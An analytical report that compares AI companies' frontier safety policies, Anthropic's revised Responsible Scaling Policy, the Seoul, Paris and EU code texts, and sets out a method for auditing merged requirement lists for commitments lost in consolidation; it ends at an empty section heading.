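| Element | Companies (of 12) | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 | None |
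| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

A merged set that kept only what all twelve policies contain would include safeguards, some form of accountability and the right to change the policy, but no thresholds and no commitment to halt development or deployment. Keeping whatever appears in at least 75 per cent of the policies would add thresholds and halting deployment, which each appear in exactly nine, but not halting development. Only six policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, combine thresholds with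 both kinds of halt, as the Seoul promise does.

The policies that do cover halting differ a good deal in what they promise.

| Company | When it applies | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | It cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | Pauses development and deployment |
| Meta | A model reaches the critical threshold and mitigation is not possible | Stops development |
| G42 | It cannot reach the security level a model needs | Pauses further development of capabilities |
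| OpenAI | A model reaches a "Critical" capability | Halts development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level | Judges whether the risk is acceptable, with examples of when it would be |
| Amazon | Its safeguards cannot appropriately mitigate a critical capability | Does not deploy |
| xAI | A model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted questions on biology and chemistry | Does not meet its own criterion for deployment |

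METR counts the first five as having conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind's is by far the weakest, because the passage METR quotes doesn't promise to stop. It says a model's risk will be acceptable if, "for example", its security matches that of other models with similar capabilities. So a badly protected model could pass if every company protected its models badly. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, can accept any remaining risk when deciding on deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing.

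### Thresholds with different baselines

Thresholds for biological weapons are harder to merge than they look, because companies measure a model's help against different baselines. Several describe a model that helps someone with little training, but OpenAI compares that help with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI and also requires additional expected harm on a severe scale. Meta's threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so Meta could argue that its own model falls below the threshold once a competitor's model offers the same help.

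If a merged requirement refers only to "significant help to novices", it loses the baseline for measuring that help. A company could compare each new model with the previous one and find only a small increase every time. xAI's limit on restricted questions differs because a better filter can bring a model within it, even if the underlying model is just as capable.

A merged list may also use "acceptable risk" as though the companies had agreed on an amount. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) contrasts the companies' policies, in which the developer decides how much risk is tolerable, with the international definition of safety, which bases that decision on the values of society.

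Anterola and colleagues suggest merging thresholds by translating them into a common unit, expected harm. For each way of carrying out an attack,

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The increase due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $5 million, so the expected harm is $100 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm becomes $225 million, and the model accounts for $125 million of it. An editor could express both a capability threshold and a harm threshold as increases in expected harm, and then see which is stricter.

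Anterola and colleagues find the method feasible for cyberattack at the level of OpenAI's "High" threshold, which roughly corresponds to Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold has no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. For biological weapons, the evidence is too limited to support a number. For AI that automates AI research, they instead propose measuring whether a model breaks the existing trend in AI progress, which covers the wording of all three companies. Their cyberattack calculations use their own assumptions about success rates and attack volumes, so the figures are illustrative, and a regulator could not adopt them as limits.

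### Company policies beside the EU code

METR also prints passages from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI beside the company policies, so readers can compare them measure by measure. The table combines METR's counts with the scores from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

| Measure in the code | What the twelve company policies contain |
|---|---|
| 4.1: measurable tiers of risk based on capabilities, at least one of which the model has not reached | Nine have thresholds, but all twelve score below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they tolerate |
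| 4.2: development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable | Nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development |
| 5.1: safeguards robust enough to withstand attempts to bypass them | All have safeguards, of varying detail |
| 8.1: defined responsibilities for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risk | All have some accountability, but seven score zero on internal audit |

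The companies have a counterpart to most of these measures, but equivalents are much harder to find. For example, the code requires measurable tiers, while Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. The comparison covers company policies as of late 2025 and does not show whether the companies comply with the code in practice. Companies are also making such comparisons themselves. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI has outlined how its work fits the code.

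METR also quotes California's frontier AI law beside the halting conditions, but the quoted passage requires much less. A large developer must describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and it could describe a review that never stops a release. Treating the two as equivalent would lose the halt, as would pairing the halting conditions with NIST's MANAGE 1.1.

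Some gaps would remain even in a perfect merge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the twelve policies on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It also combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling", which is in effect the score of a merged policy that keeps the strictest rule from all twelve.

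| Area | Median company | Best of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

A merged document that kept every leading practice would still score only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risks because, by this benchmark, the other 61 per cent was missing from the sources. Most companies score near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. On loss of control over AI (item 6), they typically describe research they hope to do rather than safeguards they will use.

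The benchmark does not suit every developer equally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from the French company Mistral about another report on company safety. Mistral publishes its model weights, so its customers decide which safety controls to build in. A merged requirement that developers control access would be hard to apply to such models, but their developers could still test them for dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights.

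### Anthropic's removal of its pause

METR's counts for Anthropic use version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that version, if a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed a stricter security standard, Anthropic would pause training until it had met the standard. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no unilateral commitment to pause.

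Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still provides for delays in two situations. In one, Anthropic has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the other, there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safety measures. Both provisions apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of leading researchers in fields such as AI or weapons development.

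If METR counts these conditional delays as halting conditions, its totals stay at nine companies for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Otherwise, they fall to eight and seven. With a cut-off of 75 per cent, halting deployment would then drop off the merged list, even if the other eleven companies had changed nothing.

Other changes would not affect the counts at all.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
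|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of weights by states | A future standard for Anthropic, never clearly defined | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower for a model that can replace an entry-level researcher | One threshold, for a model that compresses two years of past AI progress into one |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Not included |
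| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | A new threshold |
| Public reporting on overall risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not explain why it removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy. They also stress that the company kept all its existing safeguards. The losses concern its plans for more capable future models.

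The new layout could easily mislead someone extracting requirements, because one column of a table lists Anthropic's own plans and the next lists recommendations for what "a frontier developer should" do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Copying them as company commitments would overstate what Anthropic promised, but leaving them out would lose the stricter standards. A merged set needs both the plans and the recommendations, with each item labeled with who it applies to and how binding it is.

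### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the change:

- *Ambiguous thresholds.* Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests do not show that the risk is high either, which makes it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- *Politics.* Governments have given priority to competitiveness and growth, and have acted slowly on safety.
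- *Feasibility.* One company may be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

The policy also says that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is a personal defence of the policy by Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led its rewrite. Karnofsky argues that rigid commitments can bind a company to actions that turn out to be bad for safety. Karnofsky thinks others would probably see a unilateral slowdown as crying wolf, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

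The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the policy later. But he objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wants to hold the company accountable. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

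Anthropic's old promise had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic's defenders can point to this clause, but Mowshowitz replies that it was an exception for when someone else went first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to reach the thresholds first. That seems right, and it makes the change a substantial weakening even allowing for the old clause. Williams and Freund say the clause was in a footnote, so an extractor who copied only the main text would have recorded a firmer promise than Anthropic had made.

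Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding comparable transparency. But on balance they prefer the new version of Anthropic's policy, because they doubt the company would have paused in practice. Their doubt is a reason for a merged set to record how credible a promise is, but not to delete the promise while it remains in force.

Anthropic's (2026) page of updates lists three more versions of the policy between April and May 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains "free to" pause whenever it considers this appropriate. This doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, though a quick reader might count it as a halting condition. METR's index of the documents, *Published company policies*, lists version 3.1, while METR's common elements still quote version 2.2. An organisation that copied the old pause into its own requirements in 2025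 can keep it as its own rule, but can no longer cite Anthropic's current policy as the source.

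## Common texts negotiated by governments and companies

An analyst who merges documents can keep or delete a clause without asking anyone. When governments and companies write a common text, any of them can refuse to sign it. If A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ are the sets of texts that each party would accept, the common text has to be in all of them:

text ∈ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

A negotiator may accept a new duty in return for something else, or because refusing would be worse. A negotiated text can therefore include more than the duties every party already accepted. People expect bargaining to leave only those duties because each additional party can only shrink that shared set or leave it unchanged.

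Suppose, with invented numbers, that a common text has a clause requiring outside testing, which would cost a company $5 million, and that refusing to sign would cost it $1 million in bad publicity. The company would refuse. But if a law required it to show that its model is safe, and doing so without the common text would cost $8 million, the company would sign the same clause.

### Three texts and the safety checklist

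The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are voluntary promises by companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, finished in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, is a joint declaration by governments and companies. The table compares the Seoul text in AGORA, the final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), and the Paris text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

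| Checklist item | Seoul | EU code | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests for dangerous capabilities | Risk assessment and red teaming | Required | A common evaluation framework, still to be written |
| 2. Thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own, in measurable tiers | None |
| 3. Halting | No development or deployment if the risk stays above the threshold | No development, release or use unless the risk is acceptable | The means to pause, but no duty to do so |
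| 4. Protection of weights | Investment in security for unreleased weights | Required | None |
| 5. Shutdown | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall when the risk is unacceptable | A way to shut models down, even during training |
| 6. Unintended goals | Not named | Companies assess loss of control | A focus of the common framework |
| 7. Misuse | Misuse in general | Companies assess weapons and cyberattack | A focus of the common framework |
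| 8. Self-improving AI | None | A capability to consider, with no limit | None |
| 9. Independent evaluation | Considered "as appropriate" | Required, with two exemptions | Supported "where appropriate" |
| 10. Incident reports | Work toward sharing information | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Shared alerts, with no deadlines |
| 11. Whistleblowers | None | One sign of a healthy risk culture | Governments offer confidential channels |
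| 12. Restraint in racing | None | None | None |

Neither voluntary text is stricter overall. The Paris Call is stronger on shutdown, unintended goals and whistleblowers, and Seoul is stronger on thresholds, halting and model weights. None of the three texts addresses racing, perhaps because a promise to slow down puts a company at a disadvantage when its main competitors have not signed.

### What the companies accepted at Seoul

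The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the Seoul commitments. Once it qualifies risk assessment before and during training. The other three times it qualifies companies' commitments to consider external evaluations, consult their home governments about thresholds and share confidential details with trusted bodies. Companies also promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their risks.

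The promise not to develop or deploy a model has no such qualifier. The companies accepted this strong promise on the condition that they would decide when it applied. They said they kept their approaches flexible because the science was still evolving. They also exempted from public reporting any information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

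The promise went well beyond common practice. Most of the sixteen companies had no published safety framework when they signed, and they agreed to publish one by the next summit, in France. Many did not write everything they had promised into a policy. METR's list from December 2025 includes policies from ten of the sixteen, and six of those combined thresholds with both kinds of halt. Nobody could penalise the companies for falling short, which is probably one reason they had been willing to sign.

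Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that four major developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the British AI Safety Institute that access. When asked whether it would push for mandatory rules, the British government said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in Tech Monitor, but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

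According to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. The Paris Call, issued two and a half years later, contained no such thresholds.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary took part but that neither the United States nor China signed. Google and Meta, which had signed at Seoul, did not sign either.

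The published copies list different governments and companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch copy, dated a day later, lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is still open to new endorsements, which explains the extra governments but not the missing company.

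The copies also differ in wording. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. The Canadian copy lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management, so someone who extracts commitments from it will miss verification.

The commitment to outside evaluation is firmer where the text names all the signatories than where it names developers alone. In one passage all the signatories, as "we", commit to strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation. In the passage on developers alone, they support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models could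 argue that refusing such tests is consistent with its existing practice. An extractor who copies the first passage will therefore record a much firmer commitment than one who copies the second.

The shutdown clause is the most demanding for developers, who commit to having mechanisms that can shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. The Seoul commitments have no equivalent, and the AI Act's article on human oversight covers only high-risk systems. But the clause doesn't require developers to use these mechanisms at any level of risk. Combining it with the Seoul promise to halt would add that requirement.

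The words "within their control" also exclude copies of a model that other people run after its developer has published the weights. This suits signatories such as Mistral, which publishes model weights, and Hugging Face, which hosts them. Developers acknowledge, in a single sentence, both the danger of people removing the safeguards from open models and the benefits of such models for research, innovation and safety, but they make no specific commitment about either.

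Governments and developers are similarly split on whistleblower protection. Governments *commit* to offer confidential channels for people who raise concerns about systemic risks. Developers only *recognise the importance* of reporting lines that protect their internal researchers. A merged requirement that "whistleblowers have protection" would lose this difference, and readers might assume that developers had promised protection.

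The signatories say that they want to protect the public while leaving room for research and wider use of AI, and that companies need legal certainty. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration is too weak. The declaration sets no deadline for any of its promises, whereas at Seoul the companies had at least agreed on a date for publishing their frameworks.

### A stricter call without the companies

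Seven weeks earlier, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands had signed a much stricter text, a joint statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). No companies signed it.

| Subject | September statement | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Mandatory | Part of a common framework, still to be written |
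| Outside experts | Assess models, with enough access to evaluate the risks | Developers support them "where appropriate" |
| Common thresholds | States meet when AI crosses agreed thresholds | None |
| International body | UN members should consider one that sets standards and verifies compliance | Signatories explore whether a cooperation mechanism on incidents would help |

One explanation, which may well be right, is that the companies would not have signed the September text. Another is that a government objected to mandatory testing, possibly France, Japan or the United Kingdom, which did not sign in September but appear on the Dutch list for Paris.

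The September statement also required less of its signatories than it seems to, because the governments were calling for tests that companies would have to carry out and pay for. No company had agreed to do so. In Paris, the companies made weaker promises, but about their own conduct. Merging the two texts by combining September's "mandatory" with the Paris list of signatories would produce a commitment that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft never made.

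### Three measures in the EU code

The EU code was written partly by merging and partly by bargaining. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), independent experts appointed by the EU's AI Office wrote the first draft using contributions from a public consultation. For the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they also had 354 survey replies and workshops with AI companies to draw on. Companies could refuse to sign the finished code, though they could not veto individual clauses.

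| Measure | Earlier version | Final code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | First draft: "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | Qualified evaluators with extensive access, but two exemptions | More specific and narrower |
| Incident reports | AI Act: "without undue delay" | Fixed deadlines | Stricter |
| Whistleblower protection | Third draft: a separate commitment not to retaliate | One of several signs of a healthy risk culture | Softer |

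Outside evaluation was arguably the most contentious measure, according to interface, a European think tank. The first draft, quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, gave the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as examples of who might do the testing, but did not specify how much testing would be "sufficient".

The final version is much more exact. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators need relevant technical expertise, and companies give them adequate access, which can include a model's internal activations and its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). A company could have met the first draft's wording with a few days of testing through an ordinary user account, but that would be hard to defend under the final code.

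But the duty also became narrower. As interface described it at the third-draft stage, the measure included an independent review of the company's risk management as well as tests of the model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the final wording, under which outside evaluators "conduct model evaluations". Outsiders can therefore find a model dangerous without having any say on whether the company's plan for dealing with the danger is adequate.

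A company is exempt from using outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the final code, explains the reasoning behind the first exemption. A company that releases a large, a medium and a small model together can concentrate on the largest and do little extra work on the others if they have similar safeguards. This avoids repeating expensive tests, although the speaker calls the clause "pretty broad". The second exemption will matter less if more evaluators enter the field.

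Industry representatives opposed mandatory outside assessment, while interface argued that it was essential for protecting European citizens and would also help innovation in Europe. The drafters compromised by keeping the requirement but adding exemptions. Companies still had to do more than most had been doing, and AI Frontiers sees the requirement as an answer to longstanding concerns about companies testing their own models.

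The rules on incidents became stricter without a comparable trade-off. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which they could interpret in many ways. The final code sets four deadlines for an initial report:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
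- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Three of these deadlines match those that Article 73 of the Act sets for high-risk systems. Strict numbers were easier to defend than if the drafters had invented them, because the drafters could point to a rule that legislators had already accepted. A merge that kept only what everyone agreed on would have said "without undue delay" instead of giving a number.

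Whistleblower protection lost its separate commitment in the final code. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had a commitment not to retaliate against workers who inform the AI Office about systemic risks. The final code lists non-retaliation in Measure 8.3 as one of several indicators of a healthy risk culture. A company could point to the other indicators, such as a good example from its leaders, to argue that its culture is healthy.

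EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, so workers have not lost all protection. But the separate commitment would have been most useful to a worker who knew of a serious danger that did not yet break any law.

The second draft attached performance indicators to its measures, which would have given outsiders a way to check whether a company had done what it promised. The drafters dropped these indicators in the third draft, though they tightened the reporting commitments. They presented the revision as a response to feedback on the second draft.

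### What legal backing did for the EU code

According to CSET's summary, Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models. These duties apply whether or not a company signs the code, but a company that refuses to sign has to prove that it complies without an agreed method for doing so.

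This changes the bargaining in the way the $8 million example suggests. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. Companies benefit from being able to rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, even though it does not carry the presumption of conformity that CSET attributes to it.

The four duties in Article 55 are also consistent with what happened to the three measures. Outside evaluation and incident reporting each put one of the duties into practice, and both remained requirements. Whistleblower protection, which is not among the four, became an indicator. The drafters' closing statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* refers to "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. Three measures are too few to show that the law decided everything, but drafters who must justify each clause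 under a statute will find it harder to keep one that the statute does not mention. The same constraint would apply to a clause on restraint in racing.

Unlike the Seoul and Paris texts, the code is backed by enforcement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Enforcement will be gradual, so it is too early to know how strictly the Commission will interpret phrases such as "reasonable efforts".

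Despite the code's legal backing, Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. If the code had required every company's agreement, this objection could have weakened it for all of them. The drafters did not need Meta's signature, so they could leave the clauses as they were.

The drafters could also be strict because, according to their closing statement, they wrote the safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. But the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the drafters warn that this threshold may not remain appropriate as more models pass it. If the threshold brings in dozens of smaller developers, for whom outside evaluation takes up a much larger share of the budget, it will be harder to keep the next version of the code as strict.

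## Checking a merged set for losses and limiting them

Negotiators usually know which clauses they gave up, because they argued about them, but someone who receives the finished merged list has to look for the losses.

### An audit in six steps

1. *Fix the checklist.* The auditor writes down the commitments to look for before opening the merged set.
2. *Search the sources.* This means the full documents, including the prose and the articles that the merge left out. If no source contains an item, it is absent from the sources and the audit of that item ends here.
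3. *Find the counterpart.* The auditor reads the merged text for the closest requirement, and uses trace links only to catch anything the reading missed.
4. *Score the parts.* Actor, action, condition, threshold and force each get their own score, since a requirement can keep one and lose another.
5. *Classify the outcome.* The scores show whether the commitment is kept, diluted, absorbed or dropped.
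6. *Locate the loss.* The auditor notes whether it happened in splitting, matching, grouping or rewording, so that someone can repair it there.

### Three measures

Suppose the sources contain N of the commitments on the checklist and the merged set keeps K of them. Let wᵢ be the severity of commitment i, and let kᵢ be 1 if the merge kept it and 0 if not.

Share kept = K ÷ N

Severity-weighted share = Σ wᵢkᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

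Consolidation ratio = 1 − (merged items ÷ source items)

A merge that keeps 18 of 20 commitments keeps 90 per cent of them. If the two lost ones are a duty to halt and a duty to protect model weights, an auditor might give each a weight of 10 and every other commitment a weight of 1. The weighted share kept is then 18 ÷ 38, or 47 per cent. With a weight of 2 instead of 10, it would be 82 per cent, so the auditor should publish the weights before scoring anything.

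NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* is a starting point for setting the weights because it gives the most urgent priority to safety risks that could cause serious injury or death. It also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is a good reason to print the list of grave losses next to any average.

Butt and colleagues measure reduction with a consolidation ratio that depends only on the number of source items and the number of merged controls, so splitting the sources more finely raises it. If they had cut each of their 154 items in two, the ratio for the same twelve controls would have been 96 per cent instead of 92.

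A high ratio can come partly from merging items within a single document, so it doesn't prove that the sources repeated one another. If three documents each contain the same requirements once, merging them removes two thirds of the items, and any further reduction has to come from combining items within a document. When Butt and colleagues allowed merges only within each source, the 154 items still fell to 36. So 118 of the 142 items that disappeared in their main version could have been removed without comparing documents. Some of those were probably steps of one process that belong together. But drafters usually have a reason for writing two provisions instead of one, so merges within a document deserve at least as much suspicion as merges across documents.

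Complete trace links are also weak evidence that nothing was lost, because a link stays intact however the control is worded, and a provision that nobody extracted has no link to break. Readers may also see only some of the links. Butt and colleagues report that 55 NIST subcategories have a control, but their printed catalogue lists only 28.

### Incident reports in the transport merge

The twelve controls for transport systems are a useful test because both scores are so high. The audit below compares them with ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the AI Act, but leaves out the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models.

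Incident reporting (item 10 of the checklist) shows how the scoring works. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* reproduces the original wording of the Act's main provision.

| Part | Article 73 | Incident response control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The provider of a high-risk system | Whoever runs the roadside and cloud parts | Changed |
| Action | Report to the market surveillance authority | "Detect, respond to, and learn from" incidents | Lost |
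| Condition | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | Any incident or anomaly | Widened |
| Threshold | Immediately, and within 15 days at most | None | Lost |
| Force | Law | No reference to Article 73 | Lost |

A company could run an excellent internal response, tell no authority, and satisfy the control. The commitment is therefore absorbed.

In that internal response, as Butt and colleagues describe it, the roadside operator records the event and sends a signed summary to the cloud operator. The cloud operator rates its severity, chooses a fix, updates the risk register and later confirms that the problem is gone. Nobody in this sequence contacts a market surveillance authority. This omission matters more when several organisations share a system, because the 15 days can start when the deployer learns of the incident. At the smart intersection, the road authority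 might learn of an accident a week before the provider does. Some urgent cases allow only two days, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

The scope of the merge doesn't fully explain the omission of Article 73. Butt and colleagues describe their extraction as covering Articles 8 to 15 and Annex IV, but the catalogue also cites Articles 23 to 25 and Article 72, on monitoring after sale. They excluded duties that only an outside body can carry out, but the provider files the report that Article 73 requires. Dhiman, who merged the same three texts, cites Articles 72 and 73 together, so a reader of that taxonomy can at least find the reporting duty.

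NIST's MANAGE 4.3, which covers telling people about incidents that affect them, could have filled part of the gap. The control cites it but does not mention communication. Butt and colleagues also list the documents that a company would otherwise write, and that list links MANAGE 4.3 to a record of change management and decommissioning, which is a different subject.

### The missing decision to proceed

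The risk treatment control cites MANAGE 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, which cover ranking risks, planning responses and documenting the risks that remain. No control in the printed catalogue cites MANAGE 1.1, under which an organisation determines whether development or deployment should proceed. An organisation could therefore do everything in the three cited subcategories without considering whether to proceed.

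One of them partly preserves halting. MANAGE 1.3 lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as possible responses to a serious risk, and avoiding a risk can mean abandoning the system. But the control's objective is to "implement controls to mitigate identified risks to acceptable levels", which covers only mitigation. A company that cannot reach an acceptable level has failed the control, but it could describe its mitigation as still in progress. Halting (item 3) is therefore absorbed, because the control does not require the company to stop.

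Restoring MANAGE 1.1 would be a small repair that brings back the decision about whether to proceed with an AI system. It would not restore NIST's advice about when not to proceed, because that advice is in the prose that the merge left out.

### All twelve items

| Checklist item | What the sources contain | Closest control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety testing in general | None | Absent from the sources |
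| 2. Thresholds | A documented risk tolerance that a system must not exceed | Risk treatment | Absorbed |
| 3. Halting | NIST's halt sentence and MANAGE 1.1 | Risk treatment | Absorbed |
| 4. Protection of weights | Theft of models, as an example of a security concern | Robustness and security | Absent from the sources |
| 5. Intervention and shutdown | Article 14 and MANAGE 2.4 | Override and intervention | Diluted |
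| 6. Unintended goals | Systems that depart from their intended use | None | Absent from the sources |
| 7. Misuse for weapons and cyberattack | Misuse in general, and attacks on AI systems | None | Absent from the sources |
| 8. Self-improving AI | Nothing | None | Absent from the sources |
| 9. Independent evaluation | Assessors who did not build the system | None | Dropped |
| 10. Incident reports | Article 73 and MANAGE 4.3 | Incident response | Absorbed |
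| 11. Whistleblowers | An ISO control titled "Reporting of concerns" | None | Dropped |
| 12. Restraint in racing | Nothing | None | Absent from the sources |

Six of the twelve commitments were in the sources. The merge diluted one of them, absorbed three and dropped two. Because it kept none intact, the share kept is zero however the commitments are weighted.

Of the requirements checked, shutdown lost the least in the merge. The merged control requires "human override and safe system interruption", so a company cannot claim to meet it without some way of stopping the system. The control omits NIST's trigger for shutdown and the distinction between law and voluntary guidance. It is clearer than the sources about who is responsible, because Butt and colleagues assign every control to a part of the transport system and name a typical owner for each part.

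The controls do not require independent evaluation, although the one covering "third-party AI components and services" could easily be mistaken for such a requirement. The third party in that control supplies the product being assessed. The controls omit even NIST's fairly weak version, MEASURE 1.3, which an organisation can satisfy by using internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system.

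Zero is a harsh score for a list of one-line objectives, which have little room for deadlines and conditions. Butt and colleagues also wrote the controls for traffic systems, where self-improving AI is not the main worry, and covered subjects outside the checklist, such as bias. Still, the same catalogue has a consolidation ratio of 92 per cent and no broken links, which shows how little those other scores reveal.

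These scores apply to the printed catalogue. Butt and colleagues have also released a database with all 154 items, and an auditor should check it for MANAGE 1.1, MEASURE 1.3 and the ISO control on concerns before finalizing the scores. A link in the database could change "dropped" to "absorbed", but it could not change any score to "kept", because a link does not alter the wording that staff read.

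### Agreement between auditors

Another auditor might reasonably disagree with some of these scores. For example, NIST names model theft as a common security concern, and MEASURE 2.7 covers evaluating security, so they could call the protection of weights a weak commitment that the robustness control absorbed.

Two people should score the items separately and then measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Butt and colleagues plan to use for their labels. Suppose two auditors mark 100 commitments as kept or lost:

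| | Second auditor: kept | Second auditor: lost |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor: kept | 90 | 4 |
| First auditor: lost | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 of the 100 items, or 0.92. Each marks 94 per cent as kept and 6 per cent as lost, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, far below Butt and colleagues' target of 0.70.

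The low figure is fair because the auditors found ten possible losses between them and agreed on only two. Reporting "92 per cent agreement" would hide this, since most of the agreement concerns commitments that nobody thought were in danger. For the five outcomes, weighted kappa is better because it counts confusing "kept" with "dropped" as a bigger disagreement than confusing "diluted" with "absorbed".

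Random samples are also a poor way to check rare commitments. If Butt and colleagues choose the ten NIST items for their planned study at random, any particular item, such as MANAGE 1.1, has about a one in six chance of being included. Deliberately adding the checklist items would take little extra time.

### The back-translation test

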